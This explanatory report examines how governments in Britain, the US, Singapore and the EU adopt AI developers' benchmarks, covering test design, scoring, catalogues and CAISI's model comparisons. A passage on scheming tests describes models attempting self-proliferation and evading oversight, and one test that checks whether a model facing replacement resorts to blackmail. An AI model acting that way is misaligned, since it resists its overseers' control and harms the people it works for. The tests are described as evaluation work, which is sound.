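# When AI developers' own benchmarks become government measures

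## What is a benchmark, and how can a government adopt one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that train the models, called developers, publish benchmark scores with each release and also write many of the benchmarks. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test AI models. These bodies write some tests themselves and take others from universities, companies and nonprofit groups, so a government can use a test written by one developer to help judge that developer's models and those of its rivals.

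*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), a review of the quality of 24 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric, adopted by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare methods. By this definition, a set of questions becomes a benchmark when researchers start using it this way. Governments were also using benchmarks by 2024, and the review cites Inspect, the British government's testing software, and Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act.

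### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark may contain thousands of tasks. One might be a multiple-choice question that asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere and offers oxygen, nitrogen (the correct answer), carbon dioxide and argon as options. To produce a published result, an evaluator also needs a harness (the software, tools, instructions and budget with which a model takes the test), a grader (the program, person or AI model that decides whether an answer is right) and a way to combine the marks into a summary score.

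A benchmark's author first chooses the tasks. To test knowledge of science, the author could pick the nitrogen question or a much harder one about enzymes, and the mix of easy and hard questions largely determines how high the scores will be. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their tasks only from readily available datasets. Reusing tasks can distort what a benchmark measures. For example, examiners who forbid calculators in a mathematics exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

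The harness then puts the question to the model. It may label the options with letters or digits, move nitrogen to the top of the list, or add an instruction to reply with a single letter. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 questions under 26 configurations, all of which appear in published evaluations. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another. The choice of how to get the model's answer overturned the most correct answers. The evaluator can read the model's written reply, or skip the reply and compute which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. This choice could count as part of either the harness or the grader. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once each, by one question and three questions, so first place is steadier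 than the count suggests.

In many newer tests the model works as an agent, for example by running commands to repair a piece of software, and the harness supplies its tools and time limits. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

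*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) points to a smaller effect from the harness. Its experiment ran three models on 642 tasks in three harnesses. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Even so, if about half of all runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical spread of roughly 3 percentage points between harnesses, and 2.7% to about 8 points between models. One of the three models, Inkling, also scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. All three harnesses were general-purpose, whereas the Claude comparison set a standard harness against one built by the model's own developer, which may account for much of the difference between the two results.

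Suppose the model replies "nitrogen". A strict marking rule that searches for a letter will mark this wrong. A looser rule that takes the last lone capital will read "B is right, it cannot be A" as A. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five such rules to the answers of five models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the models' ranking changed with the rule. Under the strictest rule, the smallest of three models from the same family came first. When the researchers had each model restate its final answer in a short extra step, the largest of the three rose from 82.1% to 87.1% and came first. Other benchmarks use an AI model to mark answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks did so at least in part.

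The last step is to calculate a summary score. If a model answers the nitrogen question correctly in three of five attempts, it scores 60% when the attempts are averaged, full marks when any success counts, and zero when all five must be correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, used results from 22 models on three common benchmarks, and some pairs of models may differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A published ranking can therefore be correct for the questions tested but give a buyer little information about performance on similar ones. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed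 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Contamination, saturation, held-out tests and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data. A model that has been trained on the nitrogen question and its answer can get it right by recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available models by giving them some test questions and letting them continue writing after they had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, with the reference solutions. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first of the four to last. This penalty is harsh, since the model could perhaps have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. A developer can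 also raise a score by training on close imitations of a test, which a search for leaked questions will not detect.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with values of 0.7 or more. That count depends on a generous allowance for noise, because the formula treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20. If the best and fifth-best scores on such a test were 90% and 88%, its index would be about 0.96, compared with about 0.44 if all 400 questions were counted. Counting every question would hardly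 change the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated.

A held-out test uses tasks that its holder keeps secret from the public and from the developers being tested. NIST started such a program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that it is voluntary and tests models on unseen data, at first for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but it may not keep a test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample had only four private ones, too few to settle the question.

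Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its author says it measures. The nitrogen question is fair evidence that a model knows one fact about air, but weak evidence that it can reason like a scientist. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmark papers offered evidence on construct validity. Of the papers that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a definition that was open to dispute, and "harmlessness" is a typical example of such a concept. When a concept is disputed, the person who writes the test also decides in practice what it means.

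### How a developer can stand behind a test

A benchmark's author is whoever writes, selects or edits the tasks and sets the scoring. A developer that writes its own tasks is the author, and it decides which abilities to test and how hard the questions are. A developer can also contribute to a test in other ways, and each gives it a different kind of influence.

A developer can also edit someone else's benchmark. Suppose a university publishes 1,000 questions and a developer removes 200 that it considers faulty. The shorter test may well be better, but one of the competitors chose what to leave out, and an outsider would need the list of deleted questions to check whether removing them helped that competitor's models. Mixed authorship of some sort is common, since 42.6% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused data from earlier ones.

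A developer can fund a benchmark's tasks while others write them. Depending on the contract, it may get a say over the subject matter, early access to the questions, or only an acknowledgement. A developer can also supply the model that grades the answers, including those of rival models. The same answers may then get different marks when a new version of the grader replaces the old one. A developer that hosts a public leaderboard can choose the harness and decide which runs to display, even if it had no part in writing the questions.

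These distinctions are somewhat harder to draw when AI writes the tasks. Authors used language models to generate at least some of the tasks in 31.2% of the reviewed benchmarks. A developer whose model drafted the questions may have had no part in the project, and in that case the author is the person who selected and checked them. Establishing who did what requires provenance, the record of who wrote, paid for, held, changed and had access to a benchmark.

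### Five levels of adoption

Governments use benchmarks with very different degrees of force.

| Level of adoption | What the public body does | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Puts the test in an evaluation catalogue, a published list or software library of tests | No duty |
| Run | Runs the test on named models and publishes the results | No duty, but the scores are public |
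| Recommended | Advises evaluators in official guidance to use the test | No legal duty |
| Required for a purchase | Makes a result on the test a condition of a contract | Take the test or lose the sale |
| Written into law or a binding standard | Attaches a legal duty to the test | Comply or face a penalty |

Listing is the weakest level of adoption, though it can blur into recommendation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to start by surveying public benchmarks. It names Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, as software that comes with many of them installed. This directs evaluators to both catalogues without endorsing any single test. It also asks them to record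 what each benchmark claims to measure and how well that claim holds up.

A public body may also run a test for reasons that have little to do with judging models. NIST, for example, used 22 models to demonstrate a statistical method. Official guidance may also focus more on how to test than on which test to use. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices in January 2026, which NIST expects will also inform purchasing decisions.

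Even at the upper end of the scale, an official text can require the government to build a benchmark without imposing any duty on the companies whose models are measured. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, instructs federal agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may join a voluntary framework and give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

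### The public bodies and what they can compel

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is Britain's national body for testing advanced AI. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). UK AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has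 not ruled out legislation.

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST within the Department of Commerce. It too works by agreement and cannot order a company to hand over a model, though it can publish a score that embarrasses one. In May 2026 it announced new terms with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier voluntary deals and let it test models in classified settings, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024.

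Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has binding powers over telecommunications and media companies as their regulator, but its work on AI testing is advisory. IMDA publishes a Starter Kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications that use language models, and it set up the foundation behind Moonshot.

Only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can force a developer to submit a general-purpose AI model for testing. Its enforcement powers under the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself, possibly with access to its source code. A company that refuses faces a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU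 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases, the Office can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025, and to use its formal powers only if those fail to resolve a case.

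## Which developers' benchmarks are in government catalogues, and why?

The British and Singaporean governments each helped set up a public library of AI tests, and both libraries include developers' benchmarks. Britain's, Inspect Evals, held 129 tests in June 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had written or edited at least 19 of them. Singapore's, Moonshot, offers 18 tests to go with IMDA's Starter Kit. Only one of these is a developer's own work, but developers' models mark the answers on 15.

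### Who runs Inspect Evals

Inspect is UK AISI's testing software, released as code in May 2024. Inspect Evals is a separate project, a collection of tests that run on Inspect. It began the same month with only a handful of examples, according to its *About the Register*. It officially launched in November 2024, according to *Inspect Evals*, a September 2025 funding appeal by Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that then managed the project. UK AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, had set up Inspect Evals together.

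In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire wrote for UK AISI that the Inspect Evals collection included "most of the benchmarks commonly reported by frontier model providers", meaning the companies with the most advanced models. Anyone could now use the collection to try to reproduce a developer's published score. Developers also indirectly influenced its contents from the start, because they choose which benchmarks to report. One of the four benchmarks for agents named in the announcement was Google DeepMind's own set of hacking challenges.

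UK AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the coordination of volunteers, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). Arcadia Impact valued its work up to September 2025 at about £110,000 and expected £53,000 from UK AISI for the next three months. It had requested enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff but got enough for 1.2, so it asked private donors for another $50,000.

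Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains the collection and selects its tests, though a visitor could easily think a government chose them. The download page for the November 23 release, UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), names Generality Labs as the maintainer but still lists the UK AI Security Institute as the package's author. The code is also in a British government account on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

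### How a test gets in

Until May 2026, a volunteer who wanted to add a benchmark to Inspect Evals rewrote it as Inspect code and sent it to the maintainers. The maintainers preferred tests that were well established, hard for current models and "credibly sourced". The *Technical Contribution Guide* defines a credible source as a major AI lab (its examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind), a credible academic group, or a well-known testing organisation such as METR or Scale AI. Tests from less prominent sources get lower priority, and the maintainers generally reject a test that one person designed and nobody else has published or adopted.

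The maintainers also expect results for at least one leading model, so that they can compare the new code's scores with published ones. A developer can easily run its own models on a new benchmark, whereas a small university group may struggle to pay for the runs. Neither preference is unreasonable. Abbas and her colleagues found that judging a benchmark's quality takes a lot of work and often expertise in its subject, so it is easier to rely on the publisher's reputation. But a reputable publisher can still have a conflict of interest, and the criteria don't require maintainers to check whether the benchmark's author also sells models.

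The review was fairly thorough for a project of this size. According to Abbas and colleagues, volunteers worked in groups of five to ten engineers, each of which ran for five weeks under one technical manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before coding began. Reviewers later read records of test runs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks and that no broken tool was lowering scores. They also ran leading models on part of the test and investigated any result that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Such differences were common, often because the original authors had not published their exact settings.

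This comparison shows whether the copy is faithful to the original. It does not test whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and a benchmark with errors in its answer key will pass if the copy has the same errors. The comparison is also imprecise because, to save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as they could run for $100. If a model's true score is 80%, its score on 100 random questions will be off by more than five percentage points about one time in six.

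On May 8, 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests. The collection had grown to more than 120 benchmarks, and they could no longer keep all of them working in a single package. A contributor now submits a short file that points to a fixed version of the test's code in the contributor's own online repository. Software then checks that the file has the right format, that the code is public, and that the name is not already in use.

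Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code. It checks that the test exists and looks runnable, that the description matches the test, and that the code does nothing malicious, such as mining cryptocurrency. A maintainer makes the final decision. Claude therefore helps screen tests that people may later run on Anthropic's own models. The risk seems small, because Claude is checking software and not grading any model's answers.

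The maintainers still have guidelines on scope, validity and scoring, but the Inspect Evals user guide says they are not mandatory for new entries. The page explaining the change calls the quality checks "fairly minimal", and the maintainers are considering stricter ones. A new entry is therefore closer to an index listing than an endorsement, and each one carries a warning. For example, the page for *ContractBench* describes 33 tasks that test whether an AI agent uses temporary web credentials before they expire and passes data on without corrupting it. It says Inspect Evals lists the test "for discoverability" and tells users to review the code before running it.

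### How many of the tests are developers' own?

UK AISI's public catalogue, *Evals*, gives each test's subject and size, a short description and usually a link to a paper, but it has no field for the test's author or funder. On June 20, 2026, it contained 129 entries from Inspect Evals, 11 of which had no link to a paper.

The listing alone connects 12 of the 129 entries to a developer, through a company's name in the text, the name of a software package or a link to the company's website. Another seven are OpenAI's, although the listing doesn't show this: HealthBench, PaperBench, MLE-bench, BrowseComp, GDPval, HumanEval and GSM8K. The table below counts each entry once and includes benchmarks that a developer edited as well as those it wrote. It groups entries by the listing's own headings, treating Safeguards and Scheming as safety tests, Cybersecurity as a separate category, and everything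 else as capability.

| Type of test | Entries | Developers' tests (minimum) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90 | 11 | OpenAI: SimpleQA, HealthBench, PaperBench, MLE-bench, BrowseComp, GDPval, FrontierScience, SWE-Lancer, HumanEval, GSM8K. OpenAI with others: SWE-bench Verified |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | 4 | Meta: CyberSecEval 2, 3 and 4. Google DeepMind: hacking challenges |
| Safety: Scheming | 6 | 4 | Google DeepMind: self-proliferation, self-reasoning, stealth. Anthropic: Agentic Misalignment |
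| Safety: Safeguards | 20 | None named | |
| Total | 129 | 19 | |

In 18 of the 19 cases the developer led the work, often with tasks or advice from outside professionals. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that OpenAI and the academics who created SWE-bench selected from the original benchmark. The SimpleQA entry also covers SimpleQA Verified, a version that Google researchers corrected.

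The real number is higher than 19, because university papers often have a co-author at an AI company, and a developer may have paid for a test without writing any of it. To sort all 129 entries into developers' own tests, joint work, developer-funded work and the rest, someone would have to read the affiliations and funding statements in each paper, and trace the author some other way for the 11 entries without a paper. The HealthBench entry describes a medical test with 5,000 samples but does not show that OpenAI wrote it.

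The developers' tests include SimpleQA, in which a model answers short factual questions, and BrowseComp, in which it searches the web for hard-to-find facts. In PaperBench, the model must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and SWE-Lancer uses freelance programming jobs for which clients paid $1 million in total. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and FrontierScience has 160 expert-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

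About 12% of the capability entries are known to be developers' tests, but this share probably understates their importance because many of the other entries are old. The reading test SQuAD dates from 2016 and the common-sense test HellaSwag from 2019, and both are probably saturated. Eight of OpenAI's entries, by contrast, date from October 2024 or later. Without the saturated tests, developers' tests would make up a larger share of the entries.

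Developers' share is largest among the tests for scheming, which here means a model deceiving the people in charge of it or evading their oversight. Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote four of these six tests. In Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks, a model attempts steps it would need to take to spread on its own, such as opening an email account, installing a model on a server and handling a digital wallet. Other tasks check whether a model can reason about its own environment and get around oversight. Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment makes the model an assistant at a fictional company that plans to replace it, and records whether it resorts to blackmail or other unethical acts.

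Developers may have led in this area because they employ many of the researchers who study such behaviour and can experiment on models before release. Anyone who uses the catalogue to test for scheming relies mostly on the ideas of two companies about what scheming looks like, and both have models of their own to test. This is less of a concern for cybersecurity, where nine of the 13 entries have no known AI developer behind them.

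The same web page also lists tests from Inspect Harbor, a package from Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with UK AISI. These include Google DeepMind's DeepSearchQA, Meta's MLGym-Bench, Apple's MMAU and Tencent's AutoCodeBench. *Inspect*, UK AISI's guide to the software, advertises more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI also lists Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing how models behave in invented scenarios, among Inspect's extensions. Petri can generate its scenarios automatically, so it is more a tool for making tests than a benchmark.

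### Singapore's catalogue, Starter Kit and Moonshot

Singapore started with *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*, a draft that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published in October 2023. The foundation is a nonprofit subsidiary of IMDA (AI Verify Foundation, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems*, 2025). The draft sorted existing tests by subject and recommended a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before releasing a model. Developers were not required to follow it, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* still presents it as a draft open for comment.

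Singapore's newer guidance is for companies that build applications on top of language models, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. IMDA published version 1.0 of the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) in January 2026, after a 2025 public consultation that drew comments from more than 60 companies. The voluntary kit combines advice on how to test with a list of recommended tests, which puts those tests one level above tests that are only listed.

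AI Verify Foundation does not require even the companies that join Singapore's official testing sandbox to use the kit's recommended tests or software, but it asks them to explain which parts of the kit they found irrelevant.

The software is Moonshot, which came out as an open beta on May 31, 2024, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). It combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes 18 tests from the kit that users can run in Moonshot.

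| Test in Moonshot | Number | Author | How answers are marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 13 | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Meta's Llama Guard (12), OpenAI's GPT-4o (1) |
| CyberSecEval, prompt injections | 1 | Meta | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| MMLU | 1 | University researchers | Fixed answers |
| Real Toxicity Prompts | 1 | University and nonprofit researchers | A program that detects toxic text |
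| Facts About Singapore | 1 | In-house | Fixed answers |
| Singapore Safety Questions | 1 | Not stated | Meta's Llama Guard |

Meta's CyberSecEval, which measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack a model, is the only one of the 18 that a developer wrote on its own. The 13 AILuminate tests have 1,000 prompts between them, and each covers one kind of harm, such as violent crime, hate or bad medical advice. They are harder to classify because MLCommons, which produces them, includes Google, Meta and Microsoft among its members. They are best described as joint work, in which no single company controls the questions.

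Developers have more influence over marking the tests than over writing them, so a count of authors alone would understate their role. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, marks 13 of the 18 tests, and GPT-4o marks two. On those 13 tests, which answers count as safe depends on how Meta trained Llama Guard, even when the model under test belongs to a competitor.

The foundation plans to add more developers' tests, including OpenAI's SimpleQA, Microsoft's BIPIA and a newer version of CyberSecEval. The set still follows a draft of the official guide, which listed four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. Version 1.0 of the guide added a fifth, bias in decision-making.

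Developers also have a formal role in the foundation. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* names Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce among seven premier members that set the direction of AI Verify, its older testing toolkit. IMDA is also a premier member. This gives the companies a say in how Singapore builds its testing tools, but it doesn't show that they picked the tests in Moonshot.

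### Why governments borrow tests

Good test questions take a lot of expert labour. The 100 tasks in ClassEval, a programming benchmark in Inspect Evals, took 500 hours to create. At that rate, a benchmark with 5,000 tasks, the size of HealthBench, would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Some tests also need rare expertise. GPQA, a set of science questions, is so hard that people with PhDs in the relevant field get only 65% right, according to Inspect Evals. A testing body that wanted its own versions of HealthBench, GDPval and FrontierScience would have to recruit doctors, scientists and people from dozens of other occupations. OpenAI has already paid for this work and lets anyone use the results.

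Even a free benchmark costs money to run properly. Allaire wrote that each organisation used to build its own version of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the code without outside review. Agent benchmarks were especially slow to set up because the model needs tools and a sealed-off computer. With a shared library, one team does the setup once and others can start a test with a single command.

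Borrowing also makes scores easier to compare. When UK AISI runs a benchmark for which a developer has published a score, it can compare the two results, and a large gap needs explaining. If UK AISI used only private tests that it had written itself, it could still rank models, but nobody could tell whether developers' published scores were accurate. Two governments can also compare results by running the same benchmark. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI said in a statement for the 2025 funding appeal that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from security competitions, on the one in Inspect Evals.

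Anyone, including a rival company, a university or a journalist, can also read an open benchmark's questions, rerun the test and report mistakes. Outsiders can't check a government's secret test this way, so its errors could go unnoticed for years. But openness makes contamination more likely. Abbas and colleagues suggest a trusted system for holding private test sets, but report that private sets are hard to use in their library because each owner restricts access differently.

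These are strong arguments for borrowing, though most apply equally to a university's benchmark. Developers mainly add money for experts and engineers, which matters most to a small testing body. UK AISI, with its far larger budget and staff, could afford to write more tests than the handful of people who maintain Inspect Evals. Singapore sensibly takes general tests from abroad and adds 276 in-house questions about Singapore, a subject that foreign benchmarks are likely to neglect.

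Borrowing also spreads mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central library can become a single point of failure, and that if everyone runs the same tests, the field may overlook whole areas of ability. CAISI built on the British version of Cybench, which makes the two governments' scores easier to compare, but an error in that version could have distorted both.

### A listed test may play no part in a government's judgement

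Government staff often use Inspect Evals for work that has little to do with judging a model. Arcadia Impact listed several examples in its appeal. Staff at testing bodies run a familiar benchmark to check that their equipment is set up correctly before the real tests begin, or to make sense of an odd result during them. Researchers also modify the benchmarks, for example to study whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated. UK AISI could therefore use a developer's benchmark regularly in these ways without it affecting any conclusion about a model's safety.

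The appeal printed statements from five UK AISI staff, four on testing or research teams and one software engineer, which are consistent with this. Schmatz said the Autonomous Systems team "used to" run public tests of general ability quite a bit. Ole Jorgensen of the chemistry and biology team used the library to quickly try out ideas about new models. None of the five described a decision based on a score from the library.

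Arcadia Impact wrote that many of the library's tests are used in high-stakes work, such as checks before a model's release. It was asking for money at the time and had reason to stress the library's importance, but it was also open about the faults. Six UK AISI staff and two CAISI staff had sent it feedback, and the problems it reported included tests that crashed, tools that failed without warning and errors in the underlying questions. Users did not fully trust the code and ran their own quality checks first. A government team that does this relies on its own checks at least as much as on the catalogue.

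When a government publishes its own evaluation, naming the model and the benchmark and stating what it concluded from the score, that is better evidence that it relies on the benchmark than a catalogue entry is. For example, CAISI's use of OpenAI's FrontierScience to compare models is stronger evidence of reliance than the benchmark's entry in Inspect Evals.

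## How does the US government use developers' benchmarks to compare AI models?

The US government uses developers' benchmarks mainly to measure how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In an evaluation dated May 1, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two other American models. OpenAI had helped to make two of the nine tests used to compare its own model with DeepSeek's. CAISI names it as the developer of FrontierScience, and it also helped to produce SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 won on both, but by small margins, and its overall lead would have been larger without them.

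In terms of the five levels of adoption, CAISI only ran these tests. No law attaches a consequence to the scores. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and CAISI could run V4 on servers it rented.

### The evaluations since September 2025

America's AI Action Plan, President Trump's policy programme, directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the first results, comparing three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced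 that "American AI dominates".

CAISI built some of the 19 tests privately with universities and other federal agencies. The rest were public, and Tom's Hardware listed several, including SWE-bench Verified, the science test GPQA and three sets of math contest problems.

In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has no connection with Singapore's Moonshot software. The only software-engineering test in the evaluation was OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified. Kimi scored 56.2% on it, behind GPT-5 at 63.0% and Anthropic's Opus 4 at 66.7%. The gap was much wider on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that CAISI had adapted from the British version. Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

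Two more evaluations followed DeepSeek V4's in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the new model from Z.ai, a Chinese company, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. UK AISI and CAISI's joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out six days later and covered only hacking. The two tests it named did not come from AI developers: one was a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and the other was a simulated corporate network.

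CAISI published all of this under its old name. It is now CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026.

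The table below covers every capability test with a published score in the three evaluations of a single Chinese model's general abilities.

| Test | Author | Public tasks? | Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with the academics behind SWE-bench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierScience | OpenAI | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
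| MMMLU | OpenAI, translating a university test | Yes | Yes | | |
| GPQA | New York University researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | University researchers | Yes | Yes | | |
| Cybench | University researchers | Yes | Yes | | |
| CVE-Bench | University researchers | Yes | Yes | | |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon researchers | Yes | | | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit | No | | Yes | |
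| SMT 2025 | CAISI, from contest questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | CAISI, from contest questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 | CAISI, from contest questions | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI, from a university's challenges | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| PortBench | CAISI | No | | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI is the only AI developer in the author column. It contributed to two of the eight tests in December and two of the nine in both May and July. Over the same period, the number of CAISI's own tests grew from two to five. None of the hacking tests came from a developer, so CAISI has relied on OpenAI's work to measure general ability in software and science, and on its own or academics' work to measure the abilities that worry security officials most.

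FrontierScience also shows how a test can move from a catalogue into a government's published findings. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it used the British Inspect version of the test. It ran only the questions in the style of international science olympiads and left out the longer research problems. An AI model marked the short answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 each have the same rounded FrontierScience score in the July assessment as in May, so the May scores probably cover only the olympiad questions too.

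### How CAISI turns the scores into one number

A list of nine scores does not say which model is better overall, or by how much. CAISI combines them with item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have answered questions of varying difficulty. Each model is a student with an ability θ, and each task is an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

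p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older tests and the nine it ran on DeepSeek V4.

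The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI can therefore place models on one scale even when they have not all taken the same tests.

CAISI converts θ into points, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It gave GPT-5.5 a rating of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 a rating of 800, and explained that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. That figure is rounded. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI described the same kind of scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between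 11 and 18.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a given task, not to the number of tasks solved. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5's chance should be about 61% on a harder task that DeepSeek V4 solves 10% of the time, and about 99% on an easier one that DeepSeek V4 solves 90% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of those hard and easy tasks, DeepSeek V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score about 80%.

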